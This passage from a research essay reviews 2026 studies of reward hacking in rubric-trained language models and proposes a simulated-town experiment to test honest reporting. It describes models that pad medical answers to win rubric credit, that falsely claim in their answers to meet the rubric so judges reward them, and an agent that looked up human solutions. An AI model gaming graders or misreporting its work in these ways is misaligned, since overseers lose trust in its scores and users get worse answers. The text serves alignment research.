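*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker judge to supply the rewards and a stronger judge to grade some of the answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

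Both judges applied the same criteria, so this gap comes mainly from the weaker judge giving credit that the stronger one wouldn't. An honest reporter is supposed to remove this kind of error. Yang and colleagues removed some of it by hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In science, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

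### Correct verdicts and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. To check the judges, they had three leading models grade the answers against the same rubrics.

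The weak judge's errors became more common during training. Among criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge still made errors, but training wasn't steadily teaching the model to exploit it.

The answers got worse anyway. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by one.

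Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Over training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more false claims. They present this explanation as a correlation and didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

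A defender of ARC could fairly reply that "does this answer contain a false statement?" is usually a clear-cut question, and that the rubrics rarely included it. Conciseness is harder to phrase as a question, but people could at least check the answer's length.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained on medical rubrics and also tested on physician-written criteria not used in training. Its score on ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. But when the researchers cut answers by 42%, the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, which suggests that a length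 check would not have been enough to prevent the drop.

They also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than rephrasing the answer did. A model can therefore increase its reward by leaving out the most important advice and naming one more relevant item. The planner in the ten-unit example made the same kind of trade.

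Yet the physicians had put what was missing into words, as explicit criteria that a judge can apply one at a time. Whether a referral is buried can be a borderline call, but one that first appears 2,000 characters into an answer about an emergency clearly is. This is again a failure to ask the right question, though the obvious question, about length, turned out not to be it.

### Making every criterion count

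A rubric score lets an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Under ARC's checks, a plan fails if Alice is dead, however well it does on the cameras. So perhaps much of the damage comes from adding up the criteria, and wouldn't occur if a plan had to pass all of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested something close to this. It kept the medical criteria word for word but sorted them into a few groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's 54.1. Rewriting the groups and adding to each one a fault that would void its credit, such as delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. Merging everything into a single group, the closest version to ARC's rule, gave 36.9.

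Adding up criteria is thus part of the problem, but even the strictest version left the model well below where it began. One likely reason is that a longer answer still has a better chance of meeting every criterion, so a model optimized to pass with more certainty keeps adding material, much as Arbital's imagined AI keeps filling the cauldron. The untrained model also had an advantage on the physicians' criteria, because its cautious answers left out much of what the ordinary rubrics required.

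In the same experiments, the researchers tried to restrain the search by penalising the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. A strong enough penalty brought the physicians' score back up, but only because the model stopped learning much of anything. This is one method on one task, so it doesn't show that every restraint works that way. The damage also appeared quickly. In a rerun that tracked it, the score had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

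The weights assigned to a rubric's criteria also matter. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a model on rubrics for general conversation. Its win rate on a separate benchmark rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% late in training, while the rubric score kept rising. The model still did better late in training than before it, so the loss was much milder than in medicine. Some criteria required conciseness, but they carried little weight, and the model increasingly failed them.

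Xia and colleagues then compared answers separately on each broad kind of criterion, such as factual reliability or style, and weighted every kind equally. The total rubric score rose at almost the same rate as before, but the late win rate averaged 72.5%. Two models can therefore score about equally well on the same rubric and still differ in quality, because they meet different criteria.

### How far the rubric results reach

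Nearly all the judges in these rubric studies were language models, apart from the human experts who read research plans, and the model judges don't always agree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers to science questions without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. Both preferred the untrained model on medicine but strongly preferred the trained model on writing, and the researchers have no settled explanation of why writing improved when medicine got so much worse.

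The results broadly support the objection. Conciseness and completeness compete for the same space, as goods compete for a budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and training sacrificed conciseness, which was rewarded less. The results also show that this can happen when the verdicts are mostly right. But a rubric that rewards mentioning things is easy to satisfy with padding. A checklist item testing whether the parent would know to call an ambulance after reading the first two sentences would have been harder to satisfy that way.

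People can also look for weak points before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects at that stage, whereas most earlier remedies act during training. The owner in ARC's example would presumably do the same with his questions about the vault. These experiments don't show how long he could keep this up against the planner ARC has in mind, because their models have at most about 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than that planner.

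### When the model reports on itself

An AI's account of its own work is weak evidence of its quality if the account can raise its score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models trained on rubrics had begun to claim in their answers that they were correct or met the rubric, and that judges gave credit for these claims. When a judge was told to ignore such claims and regraded the flagged answers, the scores dropped. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of the prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those prompts.

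OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in its December 2025 work on "confessions". A version of GPT-5 first answered a request and then wrote a separate account of whether it had complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission didn't lower the reward for the answer. The model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and its honesty improved modestly with training. So a model can still report clear violations honestly after training, at least some of the time, but this falls far short of the guarantee ARC wants.

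A confession can leave out a fault because the model doesn't know about it, as when it misremembers a fact, or because the fault doesn't break any instruction. Suppose a model is told to mention fever, fluids and when to call a doctor, and it mentions all three in the middle of an 11,000-character answer. It can truthfully report no fault unless someone asks whether a frightened parent would find the part about the doctor. OpenAI's phrase "letter and spirit" encourages the model to report such faults unasked. That may be useful, but whether an answer follows the spirit of a request is not a clear-cut question.

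An honest report should reveal that an answer tampered with its scorer by falsely claiming to meet the rubric, but it will only confirm the marks of a bad answer that really does meet every criterion. METR saw something closer to tampering in 2025, when its agent sometimes found the human author's solution online, and it excluded those runs. An honest agent could have reported what it had done. But when the agent's changes passed every test and had no documentation, someone would still have had to ask about documentation.

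Confessions also don't test honesty about things people can't check, because developers can reward honesty directly only where they can find out what the model did.

### A direct test

A better experiment would take its answers from a simulation, which would guarantee that they are true. For example, an AI planner could propose ways to run a simulated town whose full state the computer records. Before the search begins, researchers would fix twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether everyone is alive, whether anyone has altered the cameras, and whether the residents can replace the administration within a year. A program would read the answers from the record, so there would be no judge to fool. Plans would have to pass all twenty checks, and the planner would rank those that do by how many resources they hold for the residents.

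The researchers would then vary how hard the planner searches, from picking a passing plan at random to picking the top-ranked of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 passing plans. The random level is essential because if a tenth of its plans are bad, the questions were poor before any optimization. A second set of runs could rank the plans by something harmless, such as how early in the day the buses start, to test whether the original ranking causes the harm or any strong search would. A third could train the planner on the score, since only choosing among the plans it first generates may never reach the strangest ones.

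People would supply the withheld judgment by exploring the town that each plan produced and saying whether they would accept living there. They would not know the questions, the score or the level of search. They should see the town itself rather than the planner's description of it, given how far AI systems moved people's opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Several people should judge each town, because even METR's maintainers rejected a third of the changes that their own projects had merged.

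To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad plans from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 judged towns at each of the two levels they compare. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly 4,000 at each level.

A rising curve alone still wouldn't show which side is right, because the reason could just be that twenty questions were too few. So whenever the judges rejected a town that had passed, a second team would get full access to the record and try to write a clear-cut question that this town would fail but the towns the judges liked would pass. The researchers would add the question and run the search again.

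If a few rounds of this brought the share of bad towns back to the random level, even under the strongest search, ARC's view would look much better. If the team could always write a new question but the planner always found a way around it, the team would face the endless list of patches that Arbital describes. The most damaging result for ARC would be a town that passes every question even though nearly every judge rejects it, and that the second team can't write a question to separate from the good towns, even knowing everything about it. None of the studies of code, rubrics or confessions has looked for such a case.
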